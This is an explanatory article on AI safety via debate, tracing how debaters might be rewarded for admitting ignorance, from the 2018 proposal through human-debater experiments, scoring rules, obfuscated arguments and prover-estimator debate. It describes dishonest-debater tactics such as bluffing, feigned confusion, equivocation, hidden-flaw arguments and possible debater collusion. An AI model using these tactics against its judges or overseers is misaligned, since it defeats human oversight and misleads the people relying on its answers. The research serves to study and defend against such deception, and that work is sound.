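# Letting AI debaters admit ignorance without losing the debate

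## What the 2018 debate paper proposed for questions too hard to answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and that verdict is the reward used to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and remains one of the field's main approaches, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

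Irving and his co-authors were optimistic that a debater would not have to bluff when it did not know the answer, even though learning only from winning would seem to encourage bluffing. Their first reason was that a debater could admit ignorance, argue that the ignorance was justified, and win.

### The debate game

The 2018 paper addressed machine-learning researchers, who already had two ways of teaching a system what people want. A person could demonstrate a task for the system to imitate, or could look at the system's attempts and say which was better. Both break down when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system might then point out flaws in the first system's answer, but the criticism may itself contain a flaw that the person cannot see, and so may the criticism of the criticism. Debate carries this series to its end. The game has five steps:

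1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. In the paper's running example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line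 of argument, and a debater that abandons its answer midway loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, debaters that train by playing against each other should become more honest, because honesty wins. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question, though a theorem gave it some support. The theorem assumes that the judge never errs but can carry out only quick checks, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Under those assumptions, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

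For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Irving and colleagues did not expect real debaters to solve every problem. Sometimes neither debater will know the answer, or the argument that would settle the question will be too long for the debate. A judge who hears two confident answers to such a question will still choose one, and that verdict will look the same as a sound one.

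The 2018 paper proposes instructing the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and then successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the requirement to justify the ignorance, a bare "I don't know" would win on every question, and debates would provide no information.

Since only winning counts, training favours pleading ignorance when an uninformed debater is more likely to win that way than with a confident guess. The instruction's reward for justified ignorance is meant to raise the plea's chance of winning on questions that the debate cannot settle, while the duty to defend the plea is meant to lower it on questions that the debate can settle. Both effects depend on the opponent and the judge being able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

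To show that this is possible at least in principle, the paper replaces the debate with a small game. Two players take turns moving down a branching tree whose branches end in numbers. The maximising player moves first and wants a high number, while the minimising player wants a low one. The value of the tree, *V*, is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The question for debate is whether *V* is at most 4. The debaters argue it by playing the game, with only one move each.

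In the first tree,

*V* = max(min(7, 2), min(max(5, 1), 4)) = max(2, min(5, 4)) = max(2, 4) = 4.

The claim is true, and the minimising player can prove it within the two moves allowed. If the maximising player opens towards the left branch, the minimising player replies with the 2, and if towards the right, with the 4. Either way, play ends on a number no higher than 4. The tree also contains a deeper path, leading to the 5 and the 1, which two moves cannot reach, but the minimising player doesn't need it. Arguing that the question is too deep to answer therefore fails, which is the correct result.

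The second tree differs in one number, a 10 in place of the 4:

*V* = max(min(7, 2), min(max(5, 1), 10)) = max(2, min(5, 10)) = max(2, 5) = 5.

Now the claim is false, but that can't be shown in two moves either. The maximising player opens to the right. The minimising player can reply with the 10, which is above 4 and loses at once, or step towards the 5 and the 1, where play reaches the limit with the last choice still to be made. The minimising player has no better reply, so the maximising player has shown that the value depends on moves beyond the limit, and wins by pleading ignorance.

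That victory establishes very little about *V*. If the 5 in the second tree were a 3, *V* would be max(2, min(3, 10)) = 3 and the claim would be true, but the two-move debate would run exactly as before and stop at the same place. A judge who accepts the plea rightly concludes only that two moves are too few to settle the claim.

Irving and colleagues gave a larger version of the same idea. Two debaters have 100 moves to argue over who wins a long board game under perfect play. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve in 100 steps, so she plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. Bob proves that the question was answerable if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, Alice proves that the answer depends on paths too deep for the debate. The mere existence of long paths would not help her. In Go, for example, mathematicians have constructed artificial games that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>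 moves, but professional games very rarely last more than 400.

Both examples assume strong play. Bob may fail to win in 100 moves because he is a poor player, and Alice's plea then succeeds even though a better opponent would have settled the question. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), conceded that nobody could guarantee that training would lead to optimal play.

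In the game trees, the players can see every number, and the only obstacle is the length of the debate. A larger gap is that the paper offers no comparable model of a question whose answer neither debater knows. Bluffing should be most tempting on such questions, because the opponent may be unable to refute the bluff.

Outside board games, the outcome also depends on persuasion rather than proof. On the holiday question, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, meaning that the judge finds none comparable. The outcome then depends on what the judge thinks can be compared, and a persuasive debater might be able to change that.

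### The balance problem

Irving and colleagues saw that the reward could fail in two ways. If judges accept pleas of ignorance too easily, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, which makes debate useless. Debaters go back to confident guessing if judges are too strict.

Someone who reads a thousand debates will notice the first failure, because "we cannot know" will win most of them. The second is harder to detect. Alice gives a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance, Bob cannot win by pointing that out, and the record looks like any other victory. Bob might fail because he knows no more than Alice does, or because her case is what researchers later called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find.

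Designers who see too many pleas of ignorance will solve that problem by telling judges to be stricter, but they may have no way to tell whether the stricter rule has also produced more successful bluffs. "AI safety via debate" treats such bluffs as the worse failure, saying that when a debate is beyond its judge, honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

Ignorance is a tolerable outcome only if people can safely wait for an answer. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that a debater "should be able to win a debate by admitting ignorance" on questions where people disagree too much or judge too unreliably. He added that this relied on a very strong assumption about the world, that humanity can safely be slow about certain ethical and directional decisions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*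 (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, gives the counterexample of a driver whose brakes have failed, who must dodge left or right and cannot stop to deliberate. Irving and Askell argued that for long-term safety there is usually a safe fallback, which is to do nothing yet and gather more information.

### Free choice of side, stated confidence and gambling

Other features of the 2018 design also affect whether a debater can benefit from admitting ignorance. The debaters choose what to argue for and may both choose the same position, so the rules don't force either of them to lie, whereas in a courtroom or a debating competition someone usually has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues still made the debaters compete for reward, because two debaters rewarded jointly for seeming honest to the judge could collude on a consistent set of lies.

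Because debaters are free to agree, both may rightly say that they do not know, which leaves no obvious winner. In the original five steps, the judge still picks one. The later article with Askell, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, allows ties and predicts many of them between strong debaters, since disagreeing with a true statement would lose. Free choice of answers also fits poorly with the rule against switching them. A debater that realises halfway through that its case is weaker than it thought gains nothing by admitting it, so pleading ignorance looks much safer at the start than later in the debate.

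Debaters can also be uncertain about parts of an argument. The 2018 rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in a single one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. But many good arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence, any one of which might mislead. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. If Alice says a clue is 60 per cent reliable, Bob must show that 60 is too high, because she has already admitted that the clue could be wrong.

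This rule protects honest uncertainty but penalises only overconfidence, so a debater could stay safe by attaching low confidence to everything, a smaller version of the balance problem. A proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, would also penalise understatement. "AI safety via debate" cautioned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needed experiments. Some well-founded confidence may not break down into separate points. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a system that has studied all the past weather and concludes that it will rain tomorrow, with no chain of reasons that an opponent could probe.

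A win-or-lose reward may encourage bluffing. In Go, only winning counts, so a player who is behind will often start a large, risky fight that worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to do the same. Some gambles would do no harm, such as searching for a subtle argument that might turn out to be important, but a debater could also gamble by lying.

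*AI safety via debate* suggested that a graded score might curb bluffing. The judge would give one debater, Alice, a number *a* between −1 and 1, and her opponent, Bob, would receive −*a*. Suppose that a debater who is behind can either concede its uncertainty and lose narrowly, scoring −0.1, or bluff, with a 30 per cent chance of scoring 0.6 and a 70 per cent chance of being exposed and scoring −0.8. If the judge only picked a winner, bluffing would be better, because it wins 30 per cent of the time and conceding never wins. Under the graded score, bluffing averages 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.38, so conceding is better. The judge must supply more information than a simple verdict, however, and the authors said they did not know how to ask people for such scores.

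The 2018 paper only suggested these ideas. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises it for mentioning the zero-sum payoff without formalising or analysing the game. That is harsh, since the 2018 paper includes a theorem about which questions debate can decide, but it is fair about ignorance, because no result in the paper shows when a debater gets a higher payoff by admitting ignorance than by guessing.

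### The digit experiment

The paper's only experiment with reported results did not test the idea either. It used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two players saw the whole image, and each declared which digit it was arguing for. They then took turns revealing pixels, six in all, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the debates. With four pixels the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

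The result gives some support to the central claim, in a setting where neither player could fake a pixel. The experimenters decided beforehand which player would lie, and neither player could say that the visible pixels did not settle the question. Being able to say so might have helped the honest player in some of the debates it lost. The liar did best when it argued for an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink, and it could not say that the pixels it was allowed to show might not rule out an 8.

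Irving and colleagues also built a website on which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but they played it only informally and again had one side lie. The AI systems of 2018 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues proposed that people take the debaters' places in the meantime. By 2026 researchers could run AI debates in ordinary language before both human and language-model judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

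## Experiments with human debaters: bluffing, stated probabilities and flaws nobody can find

In 2019 a team at OpenAI followed a suggestion to use people in place of AI debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. Two people who understood physics argued over a question in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. The team wanted them to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, because it thought honesty should have a clear advantage.

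Free-form debates went badly even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them, so the team wrote stricter rules. In each round, both debaters make two to four claims for their position, and each may then object to the other's claims. The other debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

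This rule lets an honest debater admit a small mistake and carry on. But it doesn't reward the admission itself, so a debater gains by challenging an objection whenever that offers a better chance of winning than conceding. Someone with a weak case may therefore challenge objections they know are right.

The project produced lessons about rules but very little measurement. The team had planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any arguments and after reading a single explanation. They dropped that plan and mostly debated among themselves, looking for dishonest tactics that worked and changing the rules to block them. They published no success rate to compare with the 90 per cent target. Barnes later told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators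 to test our Debate protocol* advertised for outsiders skilled at deception to play the dishonest side before online judges, who had five minutes for the final round. The tactics the team reported certainly exist, but nobody knows how often they would succeed.

The team also chose questions that the honest debater could answer. They dropped one about a slinky, a coiled-spring toy, because videos showed what it did but nobody on the project could explain why. Judges could therefore assume that one debater knew the truth and was telling it, so the debates never tested the honest plea of ignorance that Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to reward. Dishonest debaters did, however, plead ignorance as a tactic.

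### Pretending not to understand

In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant, which gained them time, then changed the subject with a question of their own. A judge who knows little physics can't easily tell this from real confusion, and a rule against saying "I don't understand" would also punish honest debaters who face badly worded questions.

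Dishonest debaters also exploited vague wording in their own claims. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater used whichever meaning of "its displacement" helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

Barnes and colleagues countered both tricks with cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of what has happened since, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the later debate. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from there to the overflowing tub. If it says that the air is included, the opponent points out that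 the air escapes and does not sink. If copies contradict one another, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination also penalizes feigned ignorance. If the opponent asks a copy whether some claim is true and the copy replies that the question makes no sense, the debater can't use that claim later, because the opponent will quote the reply. A debater who was pretending may lose a step their argument needs. One who really doesn't understand the claim loses nothing, since they had no grounds for relying on it.

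This deters debaters from feigning confusion only if they need the claim. It doesn't deter a debater who just wants to use up time, and Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could still force a draw by causing delay or confusion. The rules also let a debater put the same question to about ten copies of their opponent and choose which answer to show. An honest debater who is unsure and guesses differently each time could look like a liar, so saying they are unsure is safer.

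Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters needed substitutes for copying. When an answer surprised the opponent, they could return to an earlier point and replay the debate from there. Or a teammate who had left the room could answer from the notes made up to that point, though the team had not yet tried this. The team thought cross-examination helped in practice but gave no figures.

### Scoring a stated probability

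Debaters who are unsure of a claim can say how likely they think it is, but under win-or-lose scoring an honest estimate can lose to an overstated one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a claim with a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to overstate their confidence.

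Barnes and Christiano's solution was to train debaters to maximise their average score under a proper scoring rule, which turns the 2018 suggestion of graded scores into something definite. Each debater receives the logarithm of the probability that they gave to the actual outcome, and their gain is the difference between their score and the opponent's. With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat. When the claim is true, the honest debater loses ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02 nats. When it is false, the honest debater had allowed a 2 per cent chance of that and the opponent only 0.01 per cent, so the honest debater gains ln(200), about 5.3 nats. The average gain is

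0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ −0.020 + 0.106 = 0.086 nats.

The honest debater still comes off slightly worse in 98 debates out of 100, but the other two more than make up for it.

The same rule can reward a plain "I don't know". Suppose the claim is a coin flip, and one debater says 50 per cent while the other bluffs with 99.9. The first debater's average gain is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76 nats.

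Saying 50 per cent to everything would not work, however. If the claim is 90 per cent likely and the opponent correctly says so, the debater who says 50 averages

0.9 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.37 nats.

In theory, the logarithmic rule solves both halves of the balance problem, because a debater who doesn't know the answer does better by admitting it than by bluffing, but still loses to an opponent who knows more.

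All of this assumes that someone finds out whether the claim is true. A weather forecast can be scored against the next day's weather, but a debate has to be scored against the judge's verdict, so debaters score best by predicting the verdict. If 20 out of 1,000 claims like the one above are false, stating 98 per cent scores better than stating 99.99 per cent as long as the judge accepts the true claims and catches at least four of the false ones. But if the judge catches only ten, the best figure to state is 99 per cent, and if the bluffer can persuade the judge to accept all 20, bluffing scores best.

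Judges are open to persuasion of that kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one language-model judge, so ordinary speeches may have less effect. Still, an error of that size would outweigh the two-point difference between 98 per cent and near-certainty.

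### Obfuscated arguments

Scoring rules don't help when nobody can find the claim to score. Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that the distances were equal if no energy was lost, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. That argument had to be wrong, but Barnes couldn't find the flaw when arguing the honest side.

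Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. Mathematicians know that it is the product of two large primes, but nobody has published those primes.

The honest debater runs a test that identifies the number as composite, and then proves in two steps that the test is reliable:

1. A certain lemma is true.
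2. If the lemma is true, the test never wrongly calls a number composite.

The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor from X upwards.

Every composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the second range can stop at the square root. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be above or below it.

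The honest debater knows that one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false. A debater who could tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly splitting the range, so the honest debater can only reply, "One of these steps is wrong, and I don't know which." The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

More rounds do not help the judge tell them apart. If the honest debater picks a half at random in each round, then after 20 rounds the chance that the debate is still on the part of the range that contains a factor is about one in a million. The judge looks at the last small range, finds no factor in it, and the false argument survives. An earlier rule made this worse by having debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. The team expected an honest debater to recover those points by exposing a flaw, but one who is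 searching blindly keeps losing points.

The judge sees much the same thing whether the honest debater is attacking a flawed argument or the dishonest debater is attacking a sound one. One side says that a long argument is sound, the other says that it must contain a flaw somewhere, and the step that the judge checks turns out to be correct. This is likely even when the argument is flawed, because almost all of its steps are correct. If the judge accepts "there is a flaw but I can't find it", a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, however sound, but if the judge rejects it, a well-hidden error stands.

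An honest debater could break the tie by justifying their ignorance, which here means showing the judge that a flaw in the opponent's argument would be hard to find, while a flaw in their own would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano thought this might well work for RSA-2048, because checking a proof about a primality test is clearly easier than factoring the number. They saw no such difference in their physics questions, where an expert might find an approach suspicious without being able to explain why to a layperson.

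They also gave a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second. Splitting each claim in the same way, to a depth of ten, produces 1,024 small claims. Only one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

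Stated probabilities can describe this situation only if each one takes account of earlier answers. If the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example gives each of the dishonest debater's two claims 50 per cent, the judge may multiply them and conclude that there is a 25 per cent chance that both are true, although the honest debater is certain that at least one is false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters judge each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater then gives the first claim 50 per cent and the second zero. These figures correctly express what the honest debater knows, but the judge cannot confirm them, because the dishonest debater can give the same two figures for the steps of the honest proof.

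Long arguments also leave the debaters disagreeing about very little at each step. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. The largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100 per cent against 96. Small doubts add up, since 30 independent claims that are each 96 per cent likely have only a 29 per cent chance of all being true. The judge must be extremely sure to settle a disagreement this narrow. If "roughly 100" means 99.9, the logarithmic rule favours it over 96 only when the judge thinks the claim at least 98.9 per cent likely. Barnes and Christiano said that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident, and that this was probably unreasonable.

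The evidence for obfuscated arguments is suggestive. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, the reply was "not systematically", and Barnes told Filan that the team's experiments had not robustly shown that debaters could produce such arguments at will. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a protocol to deal with them, is more definite and says the problem "emerged naturally in prior empirical work". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treated the problem as a subject of active research.

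### Judges who state probabilities

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a study at New York University, provided the kind of measurements that OpenAI's project had not. The researchers recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a question on it, while the judge saw only the short passages of the story that they quoted. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, which the researchers assigned to the debaters at random. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued to the judge for an answer that was wrong half the time.

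Judges stated a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and could stop whenever they liked. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer 90 per cent scored −0.15, one who gave it 50 per cent scored −1, and one who gave it 10 per cent scored −3.32. Michael and colleagues proved that this rule rewards judges on average for reporting what they believe. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score judges without relying on a fallible verdict, which Barnes and Christiano's scheme would have required.

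Judges were right in 84 per cent of the 154 human debates and 74 per cent of the 96 human consultancies. Their average scores were −0.89 and −1.24 respectively, so in consultancy they would have scored higher by saying 50 per cent at the start and stopping. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

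Judges were also better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, but they were still overconfident when they were most sure. In human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. The task was different from OpenAI's, but this result makes it hard to believe that judges can reliably be 99 per cent sure of a small step in a physics argument.

Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates. This doesn't contradict Barnes and Christiano, because they had looked for tricky cases, while Michael and colleagues' debaters could often settle a dispute by quoting the story. Michael and colleagues accepted that harder questions might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, but hoped the judge would then report a probability near 50 per cent instead of being confidently wrong.

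This leaves it to the judge to admit ignorance, because the debaters stated no probabilities. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for the answer they had been told to defend, so they did best by making the judge believe that answer, however much they doubted it. In at least one debate, even the person defending the right answer lied because they thought it would help.

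Michael and colleagues assigned sides so that every debate would contain a right answer and someone to defend it. This is a sensible way to measure judges' accuracy, but it doesn't show whether debaters who could choose their answer would admit that they did not know, or whether they would win if they did. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was, and in a tenth of their ratings they called it completely arguable. "The story doesn't settle this" may have been the best answer to some of those questions, but neither debater was allowed to give it. Three years later, the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also had to defend assigned statements and keep to one line of argument throughout.

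## Theory: payoffs and protocols that protect an honest "I don't know"

A debater who is losing a zero-sum debate has no reason to concede, because even a small chance of confusing the judge is better than a certain loss. Theorists have tried changing the payoffs and changing what a debater must do to defeat a bad argument.

### Making it cheaper to concede

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the judge score a debate one statement at a time. One debater opens with a proposal and the two then take turns, with some chance that the debate stops after each turn. The judge assesses each new statement as though nobody will answer it. If the statement seems to defeat the opponent's last argument, the speaker gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0.

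In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI says to buy a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and everyone at the office is health-conscious, which reverses the scores. The second then concedes and loses nothing more.

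The penalty for a refuted argument has to be larger than the reward for making one. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 2, and the opponent has a chance *s* of refuting a new argument. Making the argument then scores 1 − 2*s* on average, so a debater should concede when *s* is above one half. If the penalty were only 1, the average would be 1 − *s*, which is never negative. A debater with nothing true left to say would then keep talking, in case the debate stopped or the opponent missed the flaw.

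Demski assumed that every bad argument, including every bad rebuttal, has a flaw that someone could explain to the judge. If so, liars should expect to be refuted and give up early. Under the rule, a debater loses little by dropping a claim, but gets no extra reward for showing that nobody could settle the question.

These payoffs no longer add up to zero. Every successful rebuttal lowers the pair's combined score by a point, so two debaters who cared about their joint score would never argue. One of Demski's readers raised the standard objection that such payoffs may encourage debaters to collude. Demski thought this objection treated the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate result, it will teach debaters to score the point, regardless of what they might gain by cooperating. Demski accepted that a trained system could still develop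 aims of its own that favoured collusion, and left that problem to other safeguards.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Vojtech Kovarik, who had already argued that payoffs must stay zero-sum. Kovarik imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent, but would also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Suppose each debater starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning, and pointing out the flaw raises this to 55 per cent if the judge is not confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, speaking up is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, compared with 0.5 for staying silent. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, speaking up is worth only 0.495, so the debater does better to stay silent about the flaw.

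Demski agreed that this was a good reason not to penalise unclear debates, and that the broader worry about cooperation also applied to the new payoffs. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty may resign immediately to avoid a string of −2s. Honest debaters also resign immediately when they have nothing to object to, so someone reading the transcripts could not easily tell the two cases apart.

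### Letting the judge say "I don't know"

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, suggested in the comments that the judge could answer "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either get no reward or split it. Kovarik's example shows that these are very different rules. Withholding the reward punishes both debaters for an unclear debate. Splitting it keeps the total fixed, so neither debater gains by protecting the other. But a debater who expects to win less than half the time does better by persuading the judge to answer "I don't know".

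But this helps only if judges notice when they don't know. Demski described a person who has to choose a route for a travelling salesman and approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking its length. That person would never think to answer "I don't know". Shah accepted the point.

They also discussed a question that no debate could settle, which was what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, but no evidence survives. Shah thought the honest answer was that nobody can tell from current information, or at best a guess based on the usual ancient Greek diet. If the opponent disputes this, the honest debater challenges the opponent to give a better-supported answer, and the opponent fails. This is very close to the plea of ignorance that Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward. Shah's argument assumes that both sides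 play as well as possible and that the judge won't believe a detailed but invented account of the lunch.

Shah's main objection to the +1 and −2 payoffs was that they can lead an honest debater to concede to a liar. Suppose the liar opens with a false claim. The honest debater can refute it, but expects the liar to answer with a convincing false rebuttal more than half the time. Conceding then scores better, so the claim goes unchallenged, whereas in a zero-sum debate the honest debater would have contested it. Demski replied that this was "really bad", and that the chance of a successful false rebuttal would have to stay below 50 per cent in every case.

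Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can single out honesty, because nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. If liars eventually run out of rebuttals, the honest debater gets the last word, and an ordinary zero-sum debate works as well. Demski conceded that the new payoffs help only under "some pretty weird assumptions" that make debate look doomed anyway, but still hoped that false rebuttals would be harder to find during training than true ones. That would help debate under either set of payoffs.

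Demski was right to concede this, because payoffs can deter a bluff only when the opponent has a good chance of exposing it, and an obfuscated argument takes that chance away.

### Writing the argument out in full

One way to deal with hidden flaws is to ban arguments that leave anything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) dropped the 2018 assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of their protocol, the debaters keep halving a long computation, as in the prime-counting example, until the judge has a single step to check. If the computation takes *T* steps, an honest debater does on the order of *T* log *T* work, only slightly more than running the computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is, and the honest debater has the advantage even against a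 liar with unlimited computing power.

Human judgement is noisy, so some steps have no certain answer. For these steps, a debater estimates the probability that a person would approve the step, and loses only if that estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. Unlike the 2018 suggestion, this penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a debater who says 50 per cent about a step that people nearly always approve would lose.

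This protects a debater who is slightly unsure how people will judge a step, but not one who cannot find a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work. The protocol avoids them only by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, that would mean documenting in detail how and why every piece of the code works, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

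### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, keeps arguments short and changes the critic's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which is wrong. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

The first version had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined as authors of the July 2026 revision. In that version, the debate starts with Alice answering a yes-or-no question and Bob giving a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

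1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. Alice is paid if Bob's old and new probabilities disagree in the direction she predicted, and she chooses a sub-claim for the next round.

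In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and that verdict replaces the random draw. Alice's payment in each round is

weight × *a* × (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability for the claim, *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not, and *a* is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob gets the negative of this, so the game is still zero-sum. Alice also gets a small opening payment if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

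Suppose Alice's argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim 0 per cent. He gives each sub-claim 90 per cent, and says that exactly one of them is false. These figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the first check. She then picks a sub-claim and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average is

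0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

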